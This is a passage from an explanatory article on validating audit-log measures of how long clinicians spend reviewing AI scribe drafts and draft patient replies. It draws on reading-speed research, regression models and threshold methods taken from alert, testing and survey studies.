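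Automating the work doesn't remove this problem. *Identifying Electronic Health Record Tasks and Activity Using Computer Vision* (2025) trained software to recognise tasks in screen recordings. In a test on 86 minutes of real sessions, the software assigned time to the right broad task with 94% accuracy. It compared successive frames to separate activity from inactivity, and the error was larger for writing notes, where little on the screen changes, than for looking through results. The paper concludes that each task needs its own inactivity threshold. The screen changes even less when a clinician reads a draft that fits on one screen than when they type.

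Logged times can be right on average but wrong for individual visits, because the errors largely cancel out across many visits. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared logged times with those noted by observers in the room for 101 clinic visits. For physicians' logins, available for 76 visits, the mean difference was 0.2 and the standard deviation was 1.5.

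### Scripted runs in a test system

A hospital can have someone perform known tasks in a copy of the record that contains no real patients, instead of watching real clinicians. *Accuracy of Physician Electronic Health Record Usage Analytics using Clinical Test Cases* describes how a mental health hospital in Toronto did this with its Cerner system. Staff wrote scripts based on the hospital's training material and on how physicians really worked. A research assistant carried out 10 runs over three days, with deliberate pauses. A spreadsheet recorded when she finished each task, and the team could check those times against a screen recording.

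The vendor's figures differed from the recorded ones by 9% to 60%. Total time in the record and time on orders were within 20%. Time on documentation and time on chart review, the two measures closest to reviewing a draft, were off by 57% to 60% on one of the three days. The paper also reports a 124% underestimate for time on allergies, which is outside its headline range. Many reviews of AI drafts take less than 30 seconds per patient, and percentage errors grow for tasks that short, according to the paper.

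The team could trace some of the errors because it knew exactly what the assistant had done. The software sometimes assigned writing time to a different part of the chart because the writing box sat inside a larger page. It also counted a patient as seen only after the user completed a particular action, which distorted every per-patient figure. Comparing totals would have shown that there were errors without identifying their causes. The method is limited because one assistant following a script doesn't behave like 400 physicians.

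### Why a correlation of 0.98 does not validate 40 seconds

The Stanford correlation is good evidence about how accurately audit logs measure time logged in per day. Timing one draft also requires matching time to the right screen and accounting for idle time, and comparing logins and logouts doesn't test either of these. A vendor or an expert witness who cited the correlation as proof that audit logs measure time accurately would therefore be overstating it.

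The log's daily total was within 15 minutes of the recording on 83.5% of days. A 15-minute error is tolerable in a day's total, but it is more than 20 times as long as a 40-second review.

A correlation can be high despite errors of this size if the true times vary much more than the errors do. If the logged time equals the true time plus an unrelated random error, then r = s/√(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true times and e is that of the errors. An r of 0.98 means that e is about a fifth of s. For daily totals with a standard deviation of 100 minutes, the errors could therefore have a standard deviation of about 20 minutes. For review times with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the same correlation would require the errors to have a standard deviation of about 6 seconds, and the Stanford data don't show that the log is that precise.

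Constant bias also doesn't affect correlation. A log that recorded exactly half the duration of every review would correlate perfectly with the true durations, but it would make every reviewer seem to read twice as fast as she did.

### What time in notes adds together

Hospitals that don't want to process raw logs usually have a vendor's figure for time in notes. Baxter and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Epic's dashboard reported this time per day and per appointment, in monthly periods, while Cerner's averaged it over the patients for whom the clinician had signed a note. *Assessing Electronic Health Record (EHR) Use during a Major EHR Transition* describes Cerner's documentation measure as the total time to complete a patient's documentation.

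For a note that starts as an AI draft, this total combines time spent writing new text, reading the draft and editing it. It usually leaves out reading done in the scribe's own app. It may also leave out checks elsewhere in the chart, since vendors tend to report chart review separately from note writing. A clinician who leaves the draft to look up a potassium result is reviewing it well, but the vendor may count that time as chart review.

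A scribe is supposed to reduce writing, so time in notes can fall while review time increases. Suppose a doctor used to type for five minutes and reread her note for one. With a scribe, she types for two minutes and spends three reading and correcting the draft. Her total falls from six minutes to five, although her review time has tripled. The total would also be five minutes if she typed for four and a half minutes and glanced at the draft for 30 seconds.

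A short idle time-out makes the fall look larger because it excludes most silent reading but almost no typing. For example, a doctor types a note for five minutes without long pauses. The next day, she reads a draft for three minutes, scrolling every 20 seconds, and then types for two minutes. Both notes take her five minutes. With a 5-second time-out and capping, the second note is counted as 45 seconds of reading and two minutes of typing. Her measured time in notes falls by 45% because the other 135 seconds of reading aren't counted.

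This matters for results such as those from Sutter Health, a Californian health system that gave 100 clinicians an AI scribe called Abridge in April 2024. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (Stults, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared Epic's figures for the three months before and the three months after. Among the 92 clinicians with data, mean time in notes per appointment fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes. The average progress note grew from 5,683 to 5,961 characters.

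The 54-second drop could easily reflect typing that the scribe had made unnecessary, and the notes grew by fewer than 50 words, so less time on longer notes is only weak evidence that clinicians were skimming. Some of the review may also have taken place where Epic's clock couldn't record it. The scribe was not fully built into the health record at launch, and one clinician complained of having to go from the phone to Abridge to Epic when she wanted to edit in just one place. The study had no control group, and Sutter chose the participants and reassigned the licences of those who withdrew or hardly used the tool. The study is reasonable evidence that measured time fell for these clinicians, but it provides very little evidence about how they reviewed their drafts.

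Preiksaitis and colleagues had a stronger design. They analysed 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department between February 2025 and March 2026, and physicians used the scribe in 18.2% of them. After adjusting for the patient, the part of the department and the physician, they found that the scribe was associated with 72.6 fewer seconds of documentation during the shift. Notes were 690 characters shorter. Physicians may have used the scribe mainly for easy patients, so the researchers also checked activities that a scribe shouldn't affect, such as entering orders, and found little difference.

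Those checks are evidence that the scribe caused the fall, but not that physicians read less. Total time in the record fell by 56.6 seconds, 16 seconds less than documentation time did. The difference could be time spent on chart checks prompted by the draft, but it could equally be noise, since the confidence intervals overlap.

Dividing the length of these notes by the time spent on them gives a misleading reading speed. The median note with a scribe had 8,628 characters, or roughly 1,400 words, and the median documentation time was 152 seconds, which works out to nearly 570 words a minute. Notes without a scribe also come out at over 400 words a minute, faster than anyone can type, so a high rate doesn't prove that physicians weren't reading. Templates and copied text presumably fill much of both kinds of note, and the 5-second time-out shortens both times. An alarming rate for AI drafts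 is therefore hard to interpret without the same calculation for conventional notes.

### How to validate a local measure

A hospital that wants to use review times has to test them on its own system, draft by draft. The steps below check only whether the log measures time spent on the draft, not whether longer reviews catch more errors.

1. Write the rule down before looking at anyone's results. It should give the start and end events, the time-out, the treatment of longer gaps and any upper cut-off. Ask the vendor which inputs the log contains, and in particular whether scrolling is one of them.
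2. Run scripted reviews in a test copy of the record, with a screen recording and a separate clock. Include a 40-second silent reading, the same reading with scrolling, a draft opened and signed within 3 seconds, and a draft left open during a four-minute absence. Add a draft read in the scribe's app and signed in the record, one read over two visits, and one where the reader leaves to check a lab result. Repeat each several times, with and without an edit.
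3. Recalculate every run with time-outs of 5, 30, 60 and 120 seconds and with none. If a clinician's apparent speed changes greatly with the time-out, the measure cannot support a claim about her.
4. Compare the log with real reviews. Sample short and long ones, notes and messages, and different kinds of staff. Screen recordings may not last long (Stanford's system kept them for 14 days), so arrange access in advance. Sinha and colleagues' recordings did not cover Epic's phone and tablet apps, which need their own test.
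5. Put an observer or an eye tracker beside some volunteers, because a recording can't show whether anyone was looking at the screen. People may read more carefully when they know someone is watching. That makes this step a poor guide to how often they read, but it can still show how well the log times them when they do.
6. Report errors in seconds for single drafts, with a separate figure for reviews under 30 seconds. Give the median error and the range that contains 95% of the errors. If the log can be as much as 30 seconds too low, a recorded review of 5 seconds could really have lasted 35.
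7. Count how often the log shows a very short review when the recording shows a longer one. This is the mistake that could lead to a false accusation, and a small sample can easily miss it. If it never happens in 100 independent reviews, the true rate could still be about 3%, by the usual 95% limit of 3/n.
8. Settle the rule on one set of reviews and test it on another. Repeat the scripted runs after every upgrade to the health record or the scribe, since either can change which events reach the log.

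## Correcting for document length and reading speed

Forty seconds is plenty of time to read a one-line reply about a refill and far too little to read a discharge letter. Two formulas put such reviews on a common scale. For a draft of W words and a reading speed of v words per minute,

reading floor in seconds = 60 × W / v

and, for a review that took t seconds,

effective reading rate in words per minute = 60 × W / t

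The formulas give the same information, since a review is shorter than the floor exactly when its effective rate is higher than v. At 300 words a minute, a 300-word note has a floor of 60 seconds. A clinician who signs it after 30 seconds has an effective rate of 600 words a minute. Her actual reading speed may differ, because the formula assumes that she read every word once and did nothing else. Most of the difficulty is in choosing v and deciding which words and seconds to count.

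### How fast people read

Brysbaert, in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. They read fiction slightly faster, at an average of 260, because its words are shorter. Older adults and people reading English as a second language read more slowly.

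Textbooks have long given a higher figure, about 300 words a minute, which comes from experiments on university students reading easy texts. In 1901 the psychologist Edmund Huey timed twenty students reading a novel and got 321 to 355 words a minute. Miles Tinker, who ran many of the later experiments, used paragraphs at primary-school level and usually stopped the test after 1.75 minutes.

Tinker's test is closer to reviewing a draft than ordinary reading is, because students had to find and mark a word that didn't fit in each 30-word paragraph. Students read his easy paragraphs at about 309 words a minute. On the Michigan test, which had the same format but college-level text, they read 212. On the Minnesota test, with paragraphs of about 52 words, students averaged 154 in 1928 and 130 in 1978. The tests also differed in length and difficulty, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from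 searching for the wrong word. But Tinker objected to the harder tests because students traded speed against accuracy, which suggests that the odd words, like a wrong dose in a fluent sentence, were hard to notice at a normal pace.

The eye limits how fast people can read, because it takes in text during fixations, the brief pauses between its jumps. One rough calculation that Brysbaert repeats assumes that a reader sees seven letters clearly per fixation and makes four fixations a second, which gives 280 words a minute. People can read faster by skipping words and guessing from context. Huey's students reached 493 words a minute when he told them to read as fast as they could while still following the story. A 2016 review of speed reading put college-educated adults at 200 to 400 words a minute and concluded that nobody can exceed 1,000 without a severe loss of understanding.

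None of these people were clinicians. In *Reading and skimming clinical information*, Soltan, Warrington and colleagues (2025) came closer by tracking the eye movements of 28 fourth-year medical students in Leicester, England, as they read short case descriptions similar to handover notes. When told to read carefully, the students averaged 202 words a minute with a standard deviation of 75, so a rate near 280 was not unusual.

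That average is probably too low for a clinician reviewing her own draft, since she has just seen the patient and the students had not. In a second experiment, Soltan and colleagues gave students the diagnosis before a sentence listing the symptoms, which cut the time they spent looking at the sentence by about 14%. The reduction might be larger for a clinician who already knows the whole case.

The choice of speed changes the floor a great deal:

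| Speed (words per minute) | 103 words | 160 words | 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 (slow end of Brysbaert's range) | 35 s | 55 s | 137 s |
| 202 (medical students reading carefully) | 31 s | 48 s | 119 s |
| 238 (average for non-fiction) | 26 s | 40 s | 101 s |
| 300 (fast end of Brysbaert's range) | 21 s | 32 s | 80 s |
| 471 (medical students skimming) | 13 s | 20 s | 51 s |
| 1,000 (severe loss of understanding) | 6 s | 10 s | 24 s |

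Average reading speed is a poor basis for a minimum review time, because many ordinary readers are faster than 238 words a minute and would finish a 400-word note in less than 101 seconds without missing anything. Choosing the reading speed v above which a review counts as impossibly short requires more than reading research.

### What skimming loses

The 471 in the table comes from the same 28 students when Soltan and colleagues told them to skim for the general content. They went 2.3 times as fast as when they read carefully. *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks* describes an earlier experiment by Just and Carpenter, in which skimmers went about two and a half times as fast as careful readers and looked at fewer of the words.

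The Leicester students made 38 fixations per case when skimming and 83 when reading. The descriptions were roughly 75 words long, so a skimmer's eyes stopped about once every two words. Even ordinary readers don't look directly at every word. Strukelj and Niehorster (2018), in *One page of text*, cite an estimate that readers skip words of one or two letters about 76% of the time, and words of nine or ten letters only about 5%. Readers can often take in a short word without looking directly at it, but the short words in a clinical note include important ones such as "no" and "mg".

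Soltan and colleagues also tested whether skimmers react to false statements. Twenty students read sentences about medicine, some of them false, such as one claiming that type 2 diabetes can cause "panda eyes" (bruising around the eyes). When reading carefully, students averaged 2.1 seconds re-reading false sentences and 1.7 seconds re-reading true ones. When skimming, the difference shrank to less than a tenth of a second and was not significant. The researchers conclude that the skimmers weren't properly connecting the text with what they knew.

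That's a reasonable inference, but the students never had to say whether a sentence was true, so the experiment didn't measure how many errors they caught. The careful readers' reaction was also only four-tenths of a second, which is too short to show up in an audit log. A log therefore couldn't show that a clinician had paused over an error unless she then acted on it.

More time on a page doesn't guarantee more understanding. Strukelj and Niehorster gave 60 Swedish speakers 146-word pages to read normally, read thoroughly, skim or check for spelling mistakes. Compared with normal reading, thorough reading took longer and raised comprehension scores, while skimming took less time and lowered them. Spell checking took longer than normal reading but also lowered scores. A clinician who tidies a draft's wording could therefore spend more time on it than a colleague who simply reads it, yet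 understand less of it.

A clinician with an effective rate of 400 words a minute could be a fast reader, or someone who read half the draft carefully and ignored the rest, so the rate alone isn't enough to sort reviews into types. The reading researcher Ronald Carver proposed five reading "gears": 138 words a minute for memorising, 200 for learning, 300 for normal reading, 450 for skimming and 650 for scanning for a particular word. But Brysbaert found no evidence for separate gears apart from the difference between reading and scanning.

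### Thirty-one seconds in San Diego

Two of the AI drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues printed are 103 and 160 words long. At an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, they take about 26 and 40 seconds to read. The median read time among physicians with drafts was about 31 seconds, which also included time on the patient's message. At that reading speed, a physician with the median time could not have finished the longer draft, and would have had about 5 seconds for the patient's message with the shorter one.

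This doesn't prove that the drafts went unread. Those drafts were chosen as examples and are probably longer than most. In the first three weeks with drafts, physicians' median reply was 304 characters, or about 50 to 60 words. Drafts at Groningen were also around 50 words. At 238 words a minute, a 50-word draft takes 13 seconds to read. A median of 31 seconds leaves 18 seconds for a patient's message of about 70 words, so it is compatible with reading both.

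Much of the reading may also have come after the click that ended the timed period. In the 160-word example, the draft included an offer to write a prescription for a 1.75 mg dose and a promise to review the patient's records for further lab tests. In the reply she sent, the physician raised a concern about the strength, asked what the patient thought, and said she had reviewed the records and thought no further tests were needed. She could hardly have made those changes without reading the middle of the draft at some point.

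The word count is also uncertain. The 103 words appear to leave out the sign-off and the automatic disclosure line, which would add nearly 20. However, about 35 of the 103 belong to two stock sentences, one on where to find test results online and one inviting the patient to book an appointment with any questions. A physician who has seen dozens of these drafts will recognise those sentences at a glance. The other 68 words would take about 17 seconds to read.

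A quarter of read times were 15 seconds or less, enough time to read about 60 words of message and draft combined. Some of those messages were surely short, and some physicians ignored the draft and wrote their own reply. But it would be surprising if, in all the remaining cases, the physician had read both texts in full before clicking.

### A reading time that nobody measured

*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* used the same 238 words a minute to estimate how much time a scribe had saved, without timing anyone. The Melbourne researchers divided the 44,589 words that the scribe had drafted for 248 visits by 238 and got 3.1 hours of reading. They then added the time the software took to write the notes and the time a typist of average speed would need to make the clinicians' edits. The total was 10.3 hours, which is 7.1 hours less than the 17.4 hours it would take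 to type all the notes by hand.

The median draft had 168 words, so the model allows about 42 seconds to read it. That is a sensible allowance for planning, and the researchers acknowledge that the reading speed comes from the general population. But the estimated 3.1 hours of reading time would be the same whether the clinicians had read every draft twice or not at all. If they had read nothing, the actual saving would have been 10.2 hours. If they had read at the 154 words a minute from the older Minnesota test, it would have been about 5.4 hours.

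Someone quoting the study later could easily mistake "3.1 hours of review" for an observation. A vendor that uses such a figure to show that its customers review their notes is already assuming that they do.

### One note, several speeds

Clinicians read different parts of a note at different speeds. In *What do physicians read (and ignore) in electronic progress notes?*, Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014) tracked the eyes of ten hospitalists (doctors who care for hospital patients) as they read three notes. The doctors spent the most time on the impression and plan, which sets out what is wrong and what to do about it, and they read it very slowly. They read medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results very quickly, even when these contained more text. When they then gave a simulated verbal handover, only 9% of what they passed on came from outside the impression and plan.

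The sample of ten doctors is small, and a doctor preparing a handover has good reason to go straight to the plan. Someone checking a draft for mistakes ought to read differently. Still, the pattern is a strong reason to doubt estimates that assume one reading speed for a whole note.

In an invented example, a 1,000-word note has 200 words in the history, 200 in the plan and 600 in imported lists and results. A clinician reads the history and plan at 240 words a minute, which takes 100 seconds, glances at the lists for 10 seconds and signs. Her effective rate for the whole note is 545 words a minute, so she seems to have skimmed it. A colleague who skimmed all 1,000 words in the same 110 seconds would have the same rate.

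A better floor adds up the sections, each with its own word count and speed:

reading floor in seconds = 60 × (W₁/v₁ + W₂/v₂ + W₃/v₃ + …)

The minimum reading time for the invented note is 166 seconds if the clinician reads the plan at 200 words a minute, the history at 238 and the lists at 650. At 238 words a minute throughout, it is 252 seconds. The speeds of 200 and 650 are Carver's for learning and scanning, used here only to show the arithmetic. A hospital would need to measure its own clinicians' reading speeds, preferably with eye tracking during real review.

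Such speeds describe what doctors do, which may differ from what a proper review requires. If doctors barely look at medication lists, a standard based on their observed speed will count a glance as reading. This matters because some of the text that doctors read fastest is also the most likely to be wrong. Fox and colleagues found that the scribes' failures were concentrated in allergy and medication information, along with invented patient identities and, for telephone consultations, invented physical examinations.

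I think most people building a measure would find that the solution is to sort the words by their source, whatever heading they appear under. The products that Fox and colleagues tested had no access to a patient record, so the medication errors were in text that the software had written from the conversation. Such text needs to be read with full attention, while a medication list that the health record copies from the chart mostly needs a check that it's current, even though both may appear under "Medications".

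Clinicians do correct the medications section of drafts. In Melbourne, it accounted for 134 of their 1,143 changes (11.7%). Of these, 105 were additions, and 86 of the additions restored something from the transcript that the scribe had left out.

An analyst can compare each draft with the clinic's template and the patient's previous note, and label every passage as newly written, imported from the chart, or carried over from a template or an earlier visit. A claim that a clinician did not read a draft should be based only on the count of newly written words, because she may legitimately have recognised the rest. The report should also give the counts for the other two categories.

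Familiar wording can still be false, though. Fox and colleagues found that two of the three products recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place, because the consultation was by telephone. In one case the clinician said aloud that she would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, and the note still described the rash. A stock phrase such as "chest clear" takes only a moment to recognise, but it's a serious error if nobody listened to the chest. The discount should therefore apply only to reading time, and any count of errors should include the templated text in full.

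### Why dividing by length misleads

The effective reading rate corrects poorly for length because every review includes work that doesn't depend on length, such as finding the draft, recalling the patient and moving the mouse to the button. Suppose this work takes 10 seconds, and the clinician then reads 4 words a second (240 a minute). Although she reads every draft at the same speed, her effective rate is 120 words a minute for a 40-word draft, which takes 20 seconds, and 218 for a 400-word draft, which takes 110 seconds.

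The table adds a clinician who skims at 480 words a minute and one who reads nothing, with the same 10 seconds of overhead for all three.

| Effective rate (words per minute) | 40-word draft | 100-word draft | 400-word draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads at 240 | 120 | 171 | 218 |
| Skims at 480 | 160 | 267 | 400 |
| Reads nothing | 240 | 600 | 2,400 |

The skimmer with short drafts has a lower effective rate than the careful reader with long ones. The clinician who reads nothing has a rate of 240 words per minute on a 40-word draft, almost exactly Brysbaert's average for actual reading. A manager who ranked staff by effective rate would mostly be ranking them by the length of their drafts, and a clinician whose inbox was full of short refill drafts could approve them all unread and still have a normal rate.

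Real data from Groningen show the same thing. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians took roughly 55 seconds before clicking "start with draft". Dividing the median lengths of short, medium and long drafts by the time taken gives 36, 60 and 109 words a minute. The apparent reading speed triples although the time hardly changed.

The total time from last view to sending rises with draft length, from 117 seconds for the short drafts (median 34 words) to 144 for the middle group (53 words) and 198 for the long ones (100 words). A straight line through the first and last points gives a fixed time of about 75 seconds plus 1.2 seconds per word. It predicts 140 seconds for the middle group, close to the actual 144. Three medians are too few to confirm that the relationship is linear, but if the line is roughly right, nearly two-thirds of the time on a short draft went on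 things that didn't depend on its length, including reading the patient's message and deciding how to reply.

Subtracting the fixed time before dividing would work if that time were known and the same for everyone. With short drafts, a small error in estimating it can greatly distort the reading rate. If the careful reader above spends 20 seconds on 40 words and the analyst subtracts 15 seconds instead of the correct 10, her calculated rate doubles from 240 to 480 words per minute.

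Scrolling is a difficult case because it increases with document length but is not quite the same as reading. *Challenges and Opportunities to Improve the Clinician Experience Reviewing Electronic Progress Notes* is the most complete study of scrolling.

In this 2019 experiment, 23 trainee doctors each reviewed four patient cases of nine notes. They spent an average of 4.2 minutes per case scrolling, about 39% of their reading time, or nearly half a minute per note. They finished a case a minute sooner when the assessment and plan came first than when the notes followed the traditional order. When the order varied from note to note, a case took 1.9 minutes longer than with the fastest order. Two clinics with equally careful staff could therefore differ in review time just because their templates differ.

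### A regression for review time

A regression can estimate how time depends on length from the reviews themselves, with no need to assume a speed or a fixed cost. A suitable model is

log(tᵢⱼ) = α + β log(Wᵢⱼ) + uⱼ + device + visit type + document type + εᵢⱼ

Here tᵢⱼ is the time that reviewer j spent on draft i, and Wᵢⱼ is the draft's word count. The constant α sets the overall level, uⱼ is how much slower or faster reviewer j is than her colleagues, and εᵢⱼ is the residual. Logarithms suit review times because a few very long reviews would otherwise dominate the fit, and because most influences multiply the time. Tai-Seale and colleagues used a similar model, with the logarithm of read time and a term for each physician, but no term for length.

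The coefficient β measures how steeply time rises with length. Dividing time by length assumes that β is 1, so that a draft twice as long takes twice the time. The Groningen totals imply a β of about 0.5, so doubling the length adds about 40% to the time. For the invented reader with 10 seconds of overhead, β is about 0.74 between 40 and 400 words.

A single β is only an approximation when part of the review time is fixed regardless of draft length. A line fitted to that reader's 40-word and 400-word drafts predicts 47 seconds for a 126-word draft, but she takes 42. The straight line alone would make her look about 11% faster than expected on every medium-length draft. Fitting messages and notes separately, or fitting a curve, removes most of this error.

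The word count should be that of the AI draft, because the final note includes whatever the clinician added, and typing can easily take longer than reading. In the Melbourne study, clinicians added a median of 50 words per note, which would take 58 seconds at the study's assumed typing speed, compared with 42 seconds to read the median draft. A clinician who rewrites a lot will therefore look like a slow reader unless the model also has a term for the number of words changed. But edits are partly a result of careful reading, so it's worth fitting the model with and without that term to see which clinicians' estimates change.

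Device and visit type belong in the model because they change how long the same work takes, as Capio's editing times on phones and after telephone visits suggest. A term for how far behind schedule the clinician was might improve the fit, but if rushed clinicians skip the reading, it will lower the expected time on busy days and make the skipped reviews look normal. A term for each department will have the same effect if everyone in one of them signs without reading. Even the device term carries some of this risk if people who sign on their phones tend not to read.

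Zero has no logarithm, so statistical software will usually drop drafts with a recorded time of zero, sometimes without a warning.

### Reading a residual

A residual is easiest to understand as the ratio of actual to predicted review time. If the model predicts 60 seconds and the review took 15, the ratio is a quarter and the residual is log(15/60), or −1.39 in natural logarithms. A residual of zero means the review took exactly as long as predicted.

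Large negative residuals can be common even when nobody has done anything unusual. In San Diego, the middle half of read times ran from 15 to 70 seconds. If the logarithms of those times follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.1. If correcting for length and other factors reduces it to 1, about a quarter of all reviews would take less than half the expected time, and about one in twelve would take less than a quarter of it. A hospital with 10,000 reviews would then have more than 800 that took less than a quarter of the expected time.

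The expected time is also based only on how long similar reviews in the same data took. If every clinician in a hospital skims, the expected time will be the time it takes to skim, and a skimmer's residual will be close to zero. The residual should therefore be reported with the reading floor, because a review that took exactly as long as expected may still be below the floor. A review at half the expected time may also be well above it.

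Comparing a reviewer only with herself makes this problem worse, although it removes differences in reading speed, first language and habit that have nothing to do with diligence. A doctor might open every 400-word note and sign it after 10 seconds, when her colleagues take 110. The model gives her a uⱼ of about −2.4, meaning that she takes one-eleventh of the usual time. Her predicted time is then also 10 seconds, so all her residuals are near zero. A careful colleague who signs one note in 30 seconds because the phone rang has a residual of −1.3 and goes to the top of the list.

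The remedy is to look at uⱼ as well. A reviewer who takes two-thirds of the usual time may read fast, but one who takes an eleventh of it would have had to read 2,400 words a minute. She did not read those notes in the time recorded, though she may have read them earlier in the scribe's app.

When a reviewer has few reviews, many statistical packages pull the estimate of uⱼ towards zero so that chance variation is less likely to be mistaken for a habit. With a residual standard deviation of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 between reviewers, the estimate retains only about a third of a reviewer's apparent difference from her colleagues after six reviews, and nearly all of it after 600. This protects part-time staff from false alarms, but it can also make it harder to detect a new doctor who has never read a draft.

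Estimating a separate slope, β, for each reviewer gives another check on whether she read the drafts. People who read drafts take longer over longer ones, while a doctor who always signs after 10 seconds has a slope of zero. Unlike uⱼ, β doesn't depend much on reading speed, since a fast reader's times still rise with length. A usable estimate requires drafts of widely varying lengths, so this check won't work for an inbox where every draft has 40 to 60 words.

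The slope can be flat even when a clinician reads at least part of the draft. This can happen if she reads only the plan and her plans are all about the same length, or if she reads the draft in the scribe's app. At Groningen, the time after the click rose with draft length, but the time before it did not. Anyone who had fitted the model only to the time before the click would have concluded that a hundred clinicians paid no attention to the drafts.

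## Setting a threshold for a review that was too fast

Researchers who study pop-up alerts, low-stakes tests and web surveys have been working out how fast is too fast for longer than anyone has timed reviews of AI drafts. Several of their rules could be used here, but most need changing first, because a correct draft may need nothing from the clinician except a signature.

### Pop-up alerts

A pop-up alert in the health record, such as a warning that two drugs interact, stops a clinician from continuing until she responds. Its dwell time runs from when it appears to when she closes it. *Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) measured this for 25,965 drug-interaction alerts, using three years of log files. The median was 8 seconds, but the longest was 4,913 seconds, or 82 minutes, so dwell time can include time when the clinician isn't reading the alert.

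The ten most frequent alerts had a shorter median dwell time than alerts that appeared only once. Baysari, Zheng and colleagues give these medians as 7 and 11 seconds in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*. Resident physicians took longer than other prescribers, perhaps because they read more carefully or perhaps only because they had seen fewer of these alerts before. McDaniel and colleagues proposed dwell time as a measure for future research but did not set a threshold for inattention.

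Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, came closer to doing so. They timed 1.2 million alerts at Duke University's health system and found that clinicians closed 67.4% of inpatient alerts in under 3 seconds and 26.4% in under 2. They thought many of the dismissals under 2 seconds were probably habit, but could not rule out that clinicians recognised the alert, took it in and chose a response in that time. They had no data on whether longer dwell times were associated with better decisions.

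The wording of the alerts supports both interpretations. One common alert at Duke, "Allergies have not been verified during this encounter", has eight words, which an average reader can read in 2 seconds. Another, about a missing dosing weight, has 36 words. The median time for inpatient alerts of that type was 2.1 seconds, and reading all 36 words in that time would require a speed of over 1,000 words a minute. But a doctor who has seen the alert fifty times can recognize what it is about from the first three words. This explanation applies less to an AI draft, since most of its text is new each time.

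Duke also introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure during the study. Its median dwell time was 10 seconds for two months and then fell to 6. Clinicians may have stopped reading the alert, or they may have learned where the right option was. The log looks the same in both cases.

Baysari and colleagues tested whether shorter dwell times led to worse responses. They had 127 students prescribe drugs in a training system that showed some of them few alerts and others many. All the students then saw the same ten alerts. Those used to few alerts took a median of 15.6 seconds and responded correctly 86.7% of the time. Those used to the most took 10.2 seconds and were correct 86.2% of the time. Dwell time also wasn't associated with whether a response was correct. Spending a third less time therefore did no measurable harm. But 10 seconds is about four times Duke's inpatient median,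 so the experiment can't show that 2-second dismissals are harmless.

A clinician's next action can be more informative than how long she looked. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, primary care clinicians opened 616 non-interruptive alerts and went straight to the patient's chart after 208 of them (33.8%). They kept the others on screen for a median of 15 seconds. Going to the chart is good evidence that the clinician took in the alert. Clinicians who didn't go may have taken it in too, since most of the alerts only gave information and may not have called for any action.

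None of this produced a tested threshold. Ray (2026) found in a systematic review of systematic reviews that even the criteria for identifying alert fatigue are poorly defined.

### Rapid guessing in tests

Educational testing has got further, because testers can check whether an answer was right. Students taking a test that doesn't affect their grades sometimes click an answer without reading the question, which researchers call rapid guessing. In 2005 Wise and Kong proposed a measure of effort based on it, response-time effort (RTE). Each question i gets a time threshold Tᵢ. An answer that takes student j longer than Tᵢ scores 1, a faster one scores 0, and her RTE is the average over all k questions:

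RTEⱼ = (1/k) × Σᵢ [tᵢⱼ > Tᵢ]

A student who rushes 6 of 50 questions has an RTE of 0.88. Researchers commonly treat students below 0.90 as disengaged (Henriques, Leventhal and colleagues, 2026, *The Impact of Time of Day on Engagement and Performance*).

They also describe the main ways of choosing Tᵢ. The simplest is to use one fixed time for every question, but some questions take longer than others. Another is to plot the response times for a question and, if the plot has two humps, put the threshold at the dip between them. A third is to set the threshold at the longest time for which students who answered that fast or faster did no better than chance. The most practical is a normative threshold, usually 10% or 20% of the mean time all students took on the question.

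The evidence for RTE is fairly good. Henriques and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which RTE correlated at 0.72 with test performance, compared with 0.33 for students' self-reported effort. Some of that correlation may come from students who glance at a question, see that they can't answer it and guess. Their low scores would then reflect ability as well as effort.

Response time effort (RTE) is harder to apply to AI drafts than to test questions. Wise and Gao (2017), in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*, point out that RTE is meant for multiple-choice questions that students must answer before moving on. After reading such a question, a student still has to work out the answer, so an honest attempt takes much longer than a guess. A clinician only has to read and check a correct draft, so the difference can be small. For a 12-word reply about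 a refill, an honest review might take 6 seconds and approving it unread might take 4.

A normative threshold also requires many people to respond to the same item. Hundreds of students answer each test question, but usually only one clinician reviews each draft, so the typical time has to come from other drafts of similar length and type. Basing the threshold on the mean is risky because a few very long times inflate the mean. In the Stanford inbox pilot, a threshold of 20% of the mean read time would be 24 seconds. In San Diego, that threshold would flag between a quarter and a half of all reads, because it lies between the lower quartile and the median there.

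Accuracy is the most important evidence lost when a method for detecting rapid guesses on tests is applied to draft review. Rapid guesses can be identified because they are right no more often than chance, but a correct draft is correct whether or not the clinician read it before signing.

Johnston (2016) faced a similar problem with a questionnaire on whether students found their lives meaningful, which has no right answers. Her dissertation compared eight ways of setting thresholds and found support for four. Two involved inspecting plotted response times, one of them after adding a group of people known to have responded rapidly. The others were a mixture model and a normative threshold of 30% of the mean time. Tests usually use 10% or 20%, so a percentage that works in one setting may not suit another.

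A hospital could easily create its own group of known non-readers by asking some staff to open and sign drafts in a test system without reading them. Their times would show how long it takes to sign an unread draft on that software. Clinicians who sign real drafts without reading them would probably take somewhat longer, because they may pause to glance at the patient's name.

### Per-word limits in surveys

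Survey researchers have a simpler rule for online questionnaires. In *Speeding in Web Surveys*, Zhang and Conrad (2014) multiplied the number of words in each question by 300 milliseconds and counted any faster answer as speeding. The 5,523 members of a Dutch panel they studied sped on an average of 15 of 54 questions.

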